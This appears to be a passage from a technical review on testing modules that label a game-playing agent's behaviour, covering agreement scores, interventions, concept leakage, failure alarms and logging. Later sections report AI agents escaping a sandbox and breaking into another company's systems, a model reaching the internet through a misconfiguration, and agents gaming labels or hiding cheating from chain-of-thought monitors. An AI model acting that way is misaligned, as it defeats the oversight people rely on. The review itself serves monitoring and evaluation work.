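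The score also needs a baseline. In World 1, the Reasoner labelled 81% of steps "Breakout", 9% "Self-improvement", 4% "Hovering" and 6% "Prospect". If the pseudo-labels have the same proportions, a program that ignores the screen and always answers "Breakout" will be right 81% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose the module matches the pseudo-labels on 90% of steps and uses each category as often as they do. Two labellers choosing at random with those proportions would agree on this share of steps:

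0.81² + 0.09² + 0.04² + 0.06² = 0.6561 + 0.0081 + 0.0016 + 0.0036 = 0.669

Kappa is the module's improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.669) / (1 − 0.669) ≈ 0.70

The program that always answers "Breakout" has a kappa of 0, because its chance agreement is also 81%. In World 3, the largest category covers only 35% of the steps and chance agreement is 27%, so the same 90% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.86. A developer should compute these figures from the pseudo-labels of the held-out episodes, since the published proportions are the Reasoner's own output.

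Neither accuracy nor kappa shows how well the module labels a rare category. In World 1, a module that never outputs "Hovering" loses at most four percentage points of accuracy, yet those may be the steps where Mario is stuck and an operator most wants a label. The developer should therefore also report the share of each category's steps that the module labels correctly. Nasir and colleagues give no accuracy for STRAT's description head, so readers can't tell how well it labels rare categories either.

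A module with a kappa of 1 would still reproduce every fault in the formula behind its labels, so testing whether the labels describe the agent takes different evidence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robot-control models that write out their reasoning before they act, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Observers can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded explanations and actions. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the explanation to be a causal step in computing the action, and verifying that takes controlled interventions.

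### Giving two policies the same transition

One test compares two policies that do the same thing for different reasons. The evaluator saves the game just before Mario jumps, then loads it twice. The trained agent plays the first run, and a script that presses the jump button on every step, whatever is on the screen, plays the second. Both jumps produce the same frames and the same reward. The agent may have jumped to get the mushroom, but the script didn't, so a label that gives the reason for the jump should differ between the two runs.

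This test is unnecessary for the Reasoner. The Reasoner's only input is the difference between two frames, so it must give both jumps the same label.

The formula behind the pseudo-labels does slightly better because it uses the agent's critic. Suppose the reward and the average gain are both 1. If one agent's critic estimate rises from 10 to 12, the gain is 1.5 and counts as high. If another agent's critic estimate falls from 10 to 9 on the same frames, the gain is 0 and counts as low. But the formula doesn't use the actor's probabilities, so two agents with the same critic and very different actors would get the same label.

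A module that reads the agent's internal activations can label the same frames differently for different agents, but it will learn to do so only if its training labels differ too. STRAT's head gets its goal labels from the task's hidden rules. Suppose we trained such a head on each of two CoinRun agents, one that runs for the end of the level and one that mostly goes for the coin. The training label would be "get the coin" for both, so the heads would learn to describe the task rather than the agents.

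### Running the module on a random agent

An agent that presses buttons at random has no purpose, so a module meant to identify purposes should leave most of the agent's steps unlabelled, or at least give them low confidence. A module that fails this check typically produces a normal-looking set of labels. The Reasoner can't avoid this failure because each of its four categories is supposed to be a purpose.

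Guo and colleagues ran a milder version of this test. They added 0.001 to the probability of each of Mario's twelve actions, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeated this up to 19 times. Even the strongest setting only amounts to following the trained policy on about four fifths of steps and pressing a random button on the rest. They played 100 episodes at each setting in each world. The labels in World 1 changed as follows:

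| Category | Trained policy | Most added randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 56% |
| Self-improvement | 9% | 13% |
| Hovering | 4% | 23% |
| Prospect | 6% | 9% |

"Breakout" also became less common and "Hovering" more common in the other seven worlds. Random presses interrupt Mario's run, so labels that describe events accurately should change in this way. The change is weaker evidence that the labels describe the agent's purposes accurately. At the strongest setting, the agent chose about one button in five at random, yet 77% of steps in World 1 still got a label other than "Hovering".

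The published proportions don't separate the random presses from the others, but a developer can easily do so. Before each step, the program draws a random number to decide whether to use the policy or press a random button, and logs the result. The developer then knows that every logged random press was due to chance, so any purpose the module gives for it is false. If the labels on those steps look much like the rest, the module isn't detecting purpose.

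### Changing the label and watching the action

If a label helps produce the action, changing the label should sometimes change the action. Pravetz tested this on Prism, in which the policy receives only the number of the current concept. Pravetz replaced the concept in each of 500 Go positions with five alternatives in turn and checked whether the policy chose a different move. It did in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. The median rate for a single position was 80%, but in some positions the move rarely changed, perhaps because there were few sensible moves.

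The reported p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶ adds little evidence. It matches a test against a change rate of 50%, but concepts with no effect would give a rate of zero. Prism's policy has no other information about the board, so the concepts had to affect its choice of move unless it always preferred the same one.

The test also doesn't show that a concept means what a person would take it to mean, since Prism's concepts have no names. A stricter test is possible once somebody names them. If a person calls a concept "corner under attack", switching to it should make the policy defend a corner, and the person should write down that prediction before making the switch. The policy would fail this test if it changed its move but didn't defend a corner.

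For a separate network such as the Reasoner, the rate is zero by design, because the actor never receives the label. It is also zero for STRAT, because the actor doesn't read the predicted text.

Nasir and colleagues instead offer evidence that a small classifier, or probe, can read facts from STRAT's shared layers, such as whether the target is in view. But a network can contain a fact and barely use it. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a model that sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. A probe could tell with 99% accuracy, from the model's internal numbers, whether kinds of feet that never appeared in training were pointed or flat, but the part of the model that chose the robot's type made little use of this.

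A developer whose module reads the agent's activations can run a version of the intervention test by changing the activations until the label switches, then checking which action the agent takes. The change may also affect other things that the actor reads, so a useful baseline is the effect of random changes of the same size.

The developer can test the claim behind a Reasoner label by editing the game screen. If the actor jumped for the mushroom, erasing it should make the jump less likely. If the jump's probability only falls from 0.95 to 0.94, the mushroom had little effect on the actor's choice, even if the Reasoner's saliency map highlights it strongly. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable when running the model on a specific query settles whether the claim is true. It also recommends marking a test as inconclusive if the edit creates an impossible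 state or changes several meaningful things at once. In Mario, for example, erasing the mushroom from only the latest of the three stacked frames would make it seem to vanish in mid-air.

### Removing a concept

The intervention test shows whether a concept affects the next move, and removing the concept for a whole game shows how much it affects the result. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to remove whatever the explanation identifies as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. The same amount of supposedly unimportant material is then removed, which should make little difference. An explanation fails if both removals reduce performance by a similar amount.

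Pravetz removed Prism's concepts one at a time. Whenever the concept came up, the program played a random legal move instead of the policy's choice. Without any removal, the policy won all its games against GnuGo. These four concepts made the most difference over 500 games each:

| Concept removed | Share of positions | Win rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
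| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Removing any of the other concepts caused a loss of less than five percentage points. The most common concept, 47, occurred about twice as often as concept 16, but removing it caused only a fifth as large a loss. How often a label occurs is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

Pravetz describes the 51.8% as close to the level of a random player, but a random player wins only 3.5% of games, so the agent kept much of its strength. A figure caption also mentions three concepts whose removal increased the win rate, which is impossible if the baseline is 100%.

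The method replaces good moves with random ones, so it measures how much damage bad moves do in the positions that the concept covers. Concept 16 may just cover the stage of the game where mistakes lose the game. A useful control, based on the survey's procedure, is to play random moves in an equal number of positions drawn from all the concepts. If that does as much damage, concept 16 is no more important than an arbitrary group of positions. The damage from concept 47 makes this unlikely, but the control would test it directly.

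A developer can adapt this test for a separate network by replacing the actor's choices on steps with a particular label. The number of replacements must be the same for each label, because "Breakout" covers 81% of steps in World 1 and would otherwise look important for that reason alone. A larger fall for "Breakout" than for "Hovering" would show that the label picks out moments when the agent's choice matters, but not that the agent was trying to break out.

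### Predicting what the agent does next

A label that describes what drives the agent should help people predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation this way for language models that explain their own answers. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. Seeing a faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate.

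For a game-playing agent, the developer can train one program to predict the action ten steps ahead from the recent frames, and another to predict it from the frames plus the label. Suppose the first program is 60% accurate on new episodes and the second is 66% accurate. The developer should then train a third program on the frames plus labels shuffled between steps. If it also reaches 66%, the improvement came from something other than the label, such as a larger network.

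The Reasoner's label comes from two frames, so it can't add information to them. It could still help someone who can't work out as much from the frames alone, so the result would depend on who or what makes the predictions. A label based on the critic or the agent's activations could add information, because the frames don't show the agent's internal state.

The test situations matter even more. A module with the wrong label would pass on the original CoinRun levels, so the test has to include levels with the coin in a different place.

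### Randomising the network's weights

If a labelling module also produces saliency maps, a developer can easily check whether they reflect anything the network learned. The developer makes a map for a frame, replaces the network's weights with random ones, and makes the map again. The two maps should look very different. If they look alike, the map mostly reflects the frame itself. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that some explanation methods give similar outputs even after the network's parameters or its training labels have changed.

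The test is particularly relevant to the Reasoner because its input is the difference between two frames, so anything that moves stands out before the network processes it. A moving mushroom might show up in its maps even with random weights. Training a second Reasoner on shuffled labels would be a further check, since its maps should lose any connection with "Breakout".

If randomising the Reasoner's weights changed the maps, that would show only that the maps depend on the Reasoner. Randomising the actor's weights does not change the map for the same pair of frames, because the Reasoner never uses the actor.

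### When a bottleneck leaks

A bottleneck makes the agent act on its labels, which seems to avoid most of these problems. However, the values that the model passes on can contain more information than the labels people read. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that this problem, called leakage, is built into the standard design.

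In a standard concept bottleneck, each concept has its own internal number. Training requires that number to predict the concept, but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. Suppose a Mario agent has a concept "enemy near", and a value above 0.5 means yes. The network could learn to output 0.9 when there is an enemy and a pit, and 0.7 when there is only an enemy. A person reads "enemy near" both times, while the actor can use the difference to decide whether to jump over a pit. Almudévar and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a single number could encode the whole input.

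Researchers measured leakage in image classifiers by choosing a fact outside the list of concepts, such as the colour of a wall. One small network predicted the fact from the true concepts, and another predicted it from those concepts plus the model's internal numbers. Leakage is how much more uncertainty about the fact the second network removes than the first, as a share of the total uncertainty about the fact.

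Their remedy adds a third training penalty to the ones for wrong answers and wrong concepts. For each yes-or-no concept, it pulls the internal number towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the number is 3.4 for one picture with an enemy and 2.6 for another, each has a squared error of 0.16. Moving both to 3 removes the error and the difference that could have carried information about a pit. The model also adds random noise to its internal numbers, which makes any small remaining differences harder to use.

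The table shows average leakage of task-relevant facts and task accuracy. Each cell gives the results for a standard bottleneck, a light penalty and a strong penalty, in that order.

| Images | Leakage | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1%, 10.7%, 0.0% | 99.9%, 92.7%, 24.9% |
| Simple objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1%, 2.5%, 0.0% | 100.0%, 100.0%, 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5%, 18.0%, 17.6% | 73.8%, 72.4%, 70.5% |
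| Bird photographs (CUB) | 3.8%, 3.4%, 2.4% | 77.6%, 78.3%, 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the standard model identified the object's shape almost perfectly from concepts that don't determine it. Removing the leakage cut its accuracy to about 25%, so most of its success depended on information not visible in the labels. The method for removing leakage worked very well on simple objects but did little for everyday photographs, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard for varied images. They didn't test the method on an agent, whose frames may fall somewhere between simple objects and everyday photographs.

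Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected several concepts in a standard bottleneck, its error sometimes increased, because replacing the internal numbers also removed the hidden information the model was using.

Skirzyński and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no list of hidden facts. They rounded each model's own concept answers to yes or no and gave them back to the model, so an answer of 0.7 became a yes. Rounding doesn't change whether an answer is closer to yes or no, so a model that uses only the yes-or-no answers should do just as well.

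On the fictional robots, a standard bottleneck with the right concepts lost no accuracy in this test, and correcting its concepts raised its accuracy by 25.4 percentage points on the robots concerned. A bottleneck designed for machine-labelled concepts lost 11.3 points when given its own rounded answers and 14.7 points when given the correct ones, so most of this second loss came from removing the information hidden in the scores. The same test would work on a game-playing agent, with return in place of accuracy.

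A low leakage score can mean that a model bypasses its concepts. One model in these tests, ECBM, had almost no leakage by either of two standard measures. According to Skirzyński and colleagues, this was because it predicted the robot's type from the image rather than from its concepts.

Prism can't leak in this way because its policy receives only a concept number, without decimal values that could carry extra information. But a name can leave out much of what a cluster contains. If someone calls concept 16 "corner under attack" and a third of its positions have no such attack, the policy is responding to something that the name doesn't describe.

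### Labels that only summarise outcomes

A label can be useful even if it doesn't cause the agent's action. Someone supervising twenty delivery robots may only want to know which ones have stopped making progress. A label based on recent gain and movement would identify those robots, whatever the reason they stopped progressing. It would also work with robots from different manufacturers, whose internals the supervisor can't inspect.

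For a label like this, some tests should give the opposite result. Two policies that produce the same transition should get the same label, and a random agent that happens to make a large gain should get the label for a large gain. Editing the label shouldn't change the action, because the label only reports what happened. The label still has to be accurate and stable, and it has to catch the rare cases the operator cares about.

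This is the best defence of the Reasoner, but it works only if the category names describe only what a game log can confirm. Presenting "Breakout" as the purpose of an action may lead the operator to expect the agent to pursue the same purpose elsewhere, and nothing in A2CR supports that expectation.

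## Using the labels during training and at run time

Guo and colleagues propose four uses for the Reasoner: drawing saliency maps for each category, warning that the agent is about to fail, estimating how much it explores, and judging when its training is finished. The last three could work even if the labels only summarise what happened and don't describe the agent's true purposes, as long as the labels change reliably when the agent's situation does.

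### Saliency maps for each category

Grad-CAM makes a map from the Reasoner as follows:

1. Feed the frame difference to the Reasoner and choose a category, such as "Breakout".
2. The last convolutional layer outputs a set of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For each grid, calculate how much the "Breakout" score would rise if the grid's values rose, and average this over the grid. The average is the grid's weight.
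3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together, and replace any negative total with zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the frame and lay it over the picture.

Say one grid has a weight of 0.5 and another has a weight of −0.2. If their values at a mushroom are 4 and 1, the total there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If their values at a cloud are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which becomes zero, so the map highlights the mushroom and leaves the cloud dark.

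Guo and colleagues compared these maps with two older kinds. A Jacobian map shows how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A perturbation map comes from disturbing one small patch of the frame at a time, usually by blurring it, and measuring the effect on the output. In the frame with the mushroom, they found the Jacobian map unreadable. The perturbation map was clearer but marked a cloud at the top of the frame, which they call counterintuitive. The Reasoner's "Breakout" map marked only the mushroom. In two other frames the "Hovering" maps were broad, which they think suits that category. Some of the maps they drew for categories the Reasoner hadn't chosen were unclear.

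They compared the maps by eye on a few selected frames and judged them by how easy they were to understand. This is a poor standard because a map can look odd and still be right about the actor. A level of Super Mario Bros. has the same layout every time, so an agent could learn to jump when a certain cloud reaches a certain place on the screen. The map that highlights the cloud would then correctly show the reason for the jump, which the tidier map would miss. The older methods also normally explain the actor or the critic, while the new maps show what changes the Reasoner's output, so a fairer comparison would apply all three methods to the same network.

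The "Hovering" maps may also look broad because of rescaling. Programs usually rescale each map so that its brightest point has full brightness, so if nothing in the frame counts strongly towards "Hovering", weak evidence looks widespread. Printing the unscaled maximum beside each map would show whether this is happening.

The maps are also coarse. If each of the three convolutional layers halves the picture's width, an 84-pixel frame becomes a map about 11 cells wide, with each cell covering about 8 pixels. A mushroom is only about 5 pixels wide in that frame, so the map can't separate it from a block beside it.

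These maps are probably most useful for finding faults in the Reasoner. If the "Breakout" map highlights the score counter at the top of the screen, the Reasoner may have learned to rely on the counter instead of the scene, and the developer can crop the counter out and retrain. To explain the jump itself, the developer should run Grad-CAM on the actor's score for the jump button. If that map doesn't highlight the mushroom, the mushroom is a doubtful explanation of the jump, even if the Reasoner's map highlights it clearly.

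### Warning that the agent is about to fail

Guo and colleagues plotted the Reasoner's labels over one failed episode. They conclude that large short-term fluctuations in the labels mean the agent's purpose or behaviour is becoming unstable, which may end in failure. They present this as a way to detect dangerous behaviour early.

One failed episode can't support that conclusion, because the labels may switch just as quickly when Mario dodges several enemies and survives. The paper gives no rule for how much switching should trigger a warning, and it reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

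Any such rule would also have to suit the level. Two labels drawn at random from the Reasoner's usual mix would differ 33% of the time in World 1 and 73% of the time in World 3, where the mix is more even. Successive labels in real play are probably more alike than random draws, but an alarm that works in World 1 could still go off constantly in World 3.

If failures are rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong when it goes off. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 short windows of play come just before a failure. An alarm with 80% sensitivity goes off in 80 of those 100 windows. If its specificity is 90%, it also goes off in 10% of the other 9,900, which adds 990 false alarms.

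| | Before a failure | Not before a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| All windows | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, about 7%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, false alarms would have to fall from 990 to 80, which requires a specificity of 99.2%.

The result depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If 20% of the windows came before a failure, the same alarm would give 1,600 correct warnings and 800 false ones, so two thirds of its warnings would be correct. Guo and colleagues chose their training settings partly to produce more failures, so an alarm would look better on their agents than on agents that rarely fail.

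A developer could test the idea properly like this:

1. Define a failure and a useful warning before looking at any labels. For Mario, a failure could be losing a life, and a warning could count if it comes between one and five seconds earlier.
2. Record several hundred complete episodes, including successful ones, in the conditions where the agent will run.
3. Turn "switching" into a number, such as the share of the last 20 labels that differ from the label before. Use half of the episodes to choose the window and the threshold, then fix both.
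4. On the other half, measure the share of failures that had a warning, the number of false alarms per hour and how early the warnings came.
5. Try simpler alarms on the same episodes. One could go off when the critic's estimate drops sharply, and another at places in the level where Mario has often died before.

The list of dangerous places may be hard to beat because the level never changes. If label switching predicts no deaths that the list misses, it adds nothing on that level, though it might still help on a new one.

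The test needs many separate failures. Windows overlap, so 100 windows before a failure might come from only 10 failures. If the alarm preceded 8 of 10 failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If it preceded 80 of 100 failures, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

Saved recordings let developers test a new alarm on old failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This measured the warning time precisely,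 but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident, and replaying one incident can't give a false-alarm rate. A game developer can run a better test by replaying every saved failure along with the successful episodes.

### Estimating how much the agent explores

As evidence that the labels reveal exploration, Guo and colleagues offer their experiment with added random button presses, in which "Breakout" fell and "Hovering" rose in all eight worlds:

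| World | "Breakout", trained policy → most random | "Hovering", trained policy → most random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 0.04 → 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.74 → 0.56 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.28 → 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.56 → 0.35 | 0.07 → 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.47 → 0.28 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.49 → 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.09 → 0.33 |

In World 1 the share of "Breakout" varied between episodes with a standard deviation of at most 0.15, so an average over 100 episodes is accurate to within a few hundredths, which is precise enough to show that the trend is real. A single episode is much less informative. For example, a share of 0.70 would be low for the trained policy, but it is within one standard deviation of the average at the most random setting.

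The trend in the labels may show only that random presses make less progress. Adding 0.001 to each of the twelve action probabilities 19 times raises their total from 1 to 1.228. After rescaling, 0.228/1.228 = 18.6% of the agent's choices are uniformly random. (Rescaling after every increment would make it 20.3%.)

The direct effect of those presses is too small to explain the whole shift. If the policy's own choices in World 1 had kept their 81% share of "Breakout" and the random presses had never earned that label, the overall share would have fallen to 0.814 × 0.81 = 66%, but it fell to 56%. The same calculation underestimates the fall in every other world. Random presses probably also spoil the steps that follow, for example by stopping Mario in front of a pipe so he has to build up speed again. They may also kill him earlier, which changes the parts of the level that the labels cover.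 Both effects concern Mario's progress, and neither means that the agent is trying things out in order to learn.

The "prospect" category is more informative because Guo and colleagues say it may signify exploration, so it should become more common as the agent becomes more random. Between the trained policy and the most random setting, it became more common in three worlds and less common in five. They acknowledge that it shows no clear trend.

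They suggest using the label shares to estimate exploration and to choose exploration strategies for different environments. Comparing environments this way is risky because differences in the shares could come entirely from the layout of the levels. The trained policy in World 3, with no added randomness, was labelled "Breakout" on 35% of steps and "Hovering" on 28%, while the most random agent in World 1 was labelled "Breakout" on 56% and "Hovering" on 23%. From the labels alone, we would conclude that the World 3 agent explores more.

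Anyone with access to the actor can measure its randomness directly, as entropy, without a labelling module. For a policy that gives one action a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other eleven, the entropy is 0.32. After 19 increments it is 1.02. The maximum for twelve actions is 2.48.

Labels could still show how the randomness affects the agent's play. If a developer raises the entropy weight and "Breakout" stays as common, the agent has become more varied without losing progress. To test whether the labels measure exploration itself, the developer could compare two agents that travel equally far per step but differ in entropy. If the labels occur in the same proportions for both agents, they are measuring progress rather than exploration.

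### Judging when training is finished

The fourth use, which takes the least work, is to plot the proportions of the four pseudo-labels during training and treat a flat plot as a sign that training is complete. Guo and colleagues found that "Breakout" and "Self-improvement" typically rose before levelling off, "Prospect" fell, and "Hovering" changed little.

The proportions settled in all six worlds that the agent learned to finish. They kept changing in World 2, which it didn't finish, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent needed more training. In World 8, the proportions settled even though the agent kept failing just before the end. Guo and colleagues conclude that this agent was stuck with a strategy that small changes couldn't improve, and recommend changing the training settings instead of training longer.

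World 8 alone shows that stable labels don't mean success. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee success either, because gain and change can settle as easily when the agent plays badly as when it plays well.

Moving thresholds can also hide improvement. Suppose a step counts as high gain when its gain is above the average, and three steps have gains of 1, 1 and 4. The average is 2, so one step in three counts as high gain. If the agent improves until the gains are 10, 10 and 40, the average rises to 20 and a plot of the share stays flat at one in three, even though every gain is ten times larger.

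The direct measure of success is how often the agent finishes the level. The average score is a poor substitute across levels, since the World 8 agent failed with an average of 2,284 and the World 5 agent passed with 1,850. If the agent is failing, the labels might help the developer decide whether to train for longer, because the label proportions are still changing, or to adjust the settings, because they have stopped. This advice is based on one example of each case, and the paper reports no follow-up runs to check it. A simple test would be to continue several failed runs and see whether the agents whose label proportions were still changing start finishing the level more often than the others.

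### Running the module alongside a finished agent

The Reasoner needs the frames before and after an action, so its label always arrives too late to stop that action. For an agent that makes 15 decisions a second, the delay is about 0.07 seconds. An alarm that waits for 20 labels takes about 1.3 seconds, and Mario may die before then.

If some actions can't be undone, the developer needs a module that labels each action before the agent takes it. One option is to train a network on the same pseudo-labels but give it the current frames and the proposed action as input. This network would have to predict the outcome, so its labels would be less accurate than those assigned after the action, and the developer would have to measure the difference.

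Human review adds much longer delays. During OpenAI training in September 2026, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was fast for this kind of incident, but a game agent making 15 decisions a second would make about 16,000 in 18 minutes, so any response that must be quick has to be automatic.

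**Responding to a label.** A label is useful to an operator only if it changes what the operator does. For A2CR's categories, a developer could start with these responses and adjust them after a trial:

| Label | What it reports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | More gain and more change than usual | None, apart from checking a random sample |
| Self-improvement | More gain than usual, little change | None at first; if it continues, check whether the agent is collecting reward without getting closer to the goal |
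| Hovering | Little gain, little change | Wait; if it lasts longer than normal, check whether the agent is stuck |
| Prospect | Little gain, a lot of change | Check the critic's estimate; if it is falling quickly, slow the agent down or take over |
| No confident label | The module doesn't recognise the situation | Save the frames; if it happens often, check for drift |

The limits can come from the log. If 99% of "Hovering" stretches in successful episodes end within 40 steps, a stretch of more than 40 steps is a reasonable trigger. The operator shouldn't take "Prospect" as a sign that a benefit is coming, because the label also covers steps where things have gone badly.

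Some failures show up only over many steps. A delivery robot could seem to make good progress at every step and still be circling the same block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a language model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A labelling module also needs to check behaviour over longer periods, for example by measuring the robot's distance to the goal every few minutes.

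**Handling alarms.** The alarm in the earlier example went off 1,070 times. At 30 seconds per check, a person would need almost nine hours to review them all and catch 80 failures. A second automatic check can reduce this work. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and removes 95% of the false ones, 72 true and about 50 false alarms remain, so 59% of the remaining alarms are true. Eight more failures would be missed, and the calculation assumes that the two checks don't make the same mistakes. OpenAI's system for language models also uses layers of checks. According to Business Today, it starts with probes of the model's internal activity, then uses models that review its reasoning and tool use, and then agents that read the full record and decide whether to involve a person.

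The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody can tell whether an alarm is real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts: staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is a safe default for a training run or a video game, but a drone in flight needs something like a controlled landing instead.

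Monitoring also requires computation. OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security. The Reasoner roughly doubles the computation per step because it has its own copy of the agent's convolutional layers, though both networks are small.

**Detecting drift.** A module can become inaccurate without anyone changing it, because the agent may get new weights or the environment may change. For example, a Reasoner trained on bright levels may have to label dark ones. The first sign is often a change in the label proportions, but this doesn't show which change caused it. A developer who has kept the old agent and the old environment can measure the effect of each change separately by running the old agent in the new environment and the new agent in the old environment.

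In both cases the developer should also compute pseudo-labels for a sample of the new play, using the original fixed thresholds, and compare them with the module's output. If they still agree, the module is reproducing its formula and the agent's behaviour or surroundings have changed. If they don't, the module needs retraining. A new critic changes the pseudo-labels, so the developer should compute them with the old critic too.

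In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a language model's reasoning and actions, and says it evaluates this during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released datasets and code to make monitorability easier to track over time. For a labelling module, the equivalent is to repeat the accuracy check for every new version of the agent.

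**Keeping a log.** For each step, the log should contain the action, the actor's probabilities, the critic's estimate, the reward, the label and the module's score for every category. It should also record which versions of the agent, the module and the thresholds were in use, since nobody can interpret an old label without them. This comes to about 20 numbers per step, or roughly 100 megabytes a day at 15 steps a second. Uncompressed frames of 84 by 84 pixels would take about 9 gigabytes a day, so the developer may prefer to keep only those around alarms and failures, plus a random sample. The random sample is important because it can include problems that the alarm missed.

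If the log may serve as evidence after an accident, nobody should be able to alter it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of its agents' activity, partly to prevent accidental edits.

### Why the agent shouldn't earn reward for its labels

A developer could also reward the agent for good labels during training. A2CR doesn't do this, but it would take only one extra term in the reward, such as a bonus for every step labelled "Breakout". The agent could then get the bonus either by making progress or by doing something else that produces the same label, and training would reinforce whichever yields more reward.

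Suppose that running through a difficult stretch earns Mario 3 points a step and gets the "Breakout" label half the time. Suppose also that a certain way of jumping past bright scenery earns only 1 point a step, but the Reasoner labels it "Breakout" every time. With a bonus of 5 per label, the two options are worth

running: 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5

jumping: 1 + 1 × 5 = 6

The agent learns to jump. The share of steps labelled "Breakout" rises from 50% to 100%, while the points Mario earns from the game fall by two thirds. Any bonus above 4 has this effect. Before the change, an operator could take more "Breakout" labels as a sign of progress, but afterwards the label is equally common whether or not Mario is making progress.

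Penalties cause the same problem. An agent that loses points for "Hovering" may learn to move about when it should wait for an enemy to pass. The risk is probably greater when the module reads the agent's internal activations, because training could change the activations that produce the label without changing the behaviour. To change the Reasoner's label, the agent at least has to change what happens on the screen.

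A developer can also create this pressure without changing the reward. Training twenty agents and keeping the one with the fewest "Hovering" labels favours agents that avoid the label, even if they still get stuck. A single choice like this applies much weaker pressure than millions of training steps, but the developer should still confirm it with a measure that doesn't use the labels.

This differs from training in STRAT, where the agent's shared layers learn to predict labels that the simulator provides. The loss falls when a prediction is correct, so predicting a favourable but false label does not lower it.

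Developers of language models face the same choice over chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that, under these guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work should not see its chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes that it intends to. If a grader penalised that admission, the model could improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The guidelines instead recommend penalising attempts to exploit the test environment. These are recommendations, not experimental results, but the argument applies equally to behaviour labels.

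The developer of a game agent can follow the same principle. If the labels show that Mario often gets stuck at a certain pipe, the developer can add more practice at that pipe or correct the reward, without using the label in either. If the developer has a strong reason to train on the labels anyway, a second module that is not used in training can serve as a check. It should use different inputs, such as Mario's position from the game's memory, because a copy of the Reasoner would probably make the same mistakes.

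## Testing whether people understand and trust the agent better

Guo and colleagues hope that the Reasoner will help people understand and trust an agent, but they report no study with people. There also appears to be no published replication of A2CR and no field study of a deployed agent with a similar module. Researchers often propose explanation methods without testing them on users. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite a count of papers proposing counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed an AI's answer. Only 7% of those papers tested the explanations on users.

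The evidence on behaviour labels therefore has to come from studies of other kinds of explanation. These studies variously measure whether people feel they understand an agent, whether they can predict what it will do next, whether they can find out why it failed, and whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that they rely on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or worse.

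### How close the studies come to behaviour labels

The closest match is *xSRL*, a system that Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) built to explain agents that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It draws a policy graph whose arrows stand for actions, and labels some of the arrows "task decision" or "safety decision". Some of the agents have one policy for reaching the goal and another for avoiding danger. The label shows which policy made most of the decisions in the corresponding group of situations, according to a log.

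*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested how people work with image classifiers that use concept bottlenecks. Like behaviour labels, the concepts give people named categories next to a decision, but they describe a picture rather than the purpose of an action.

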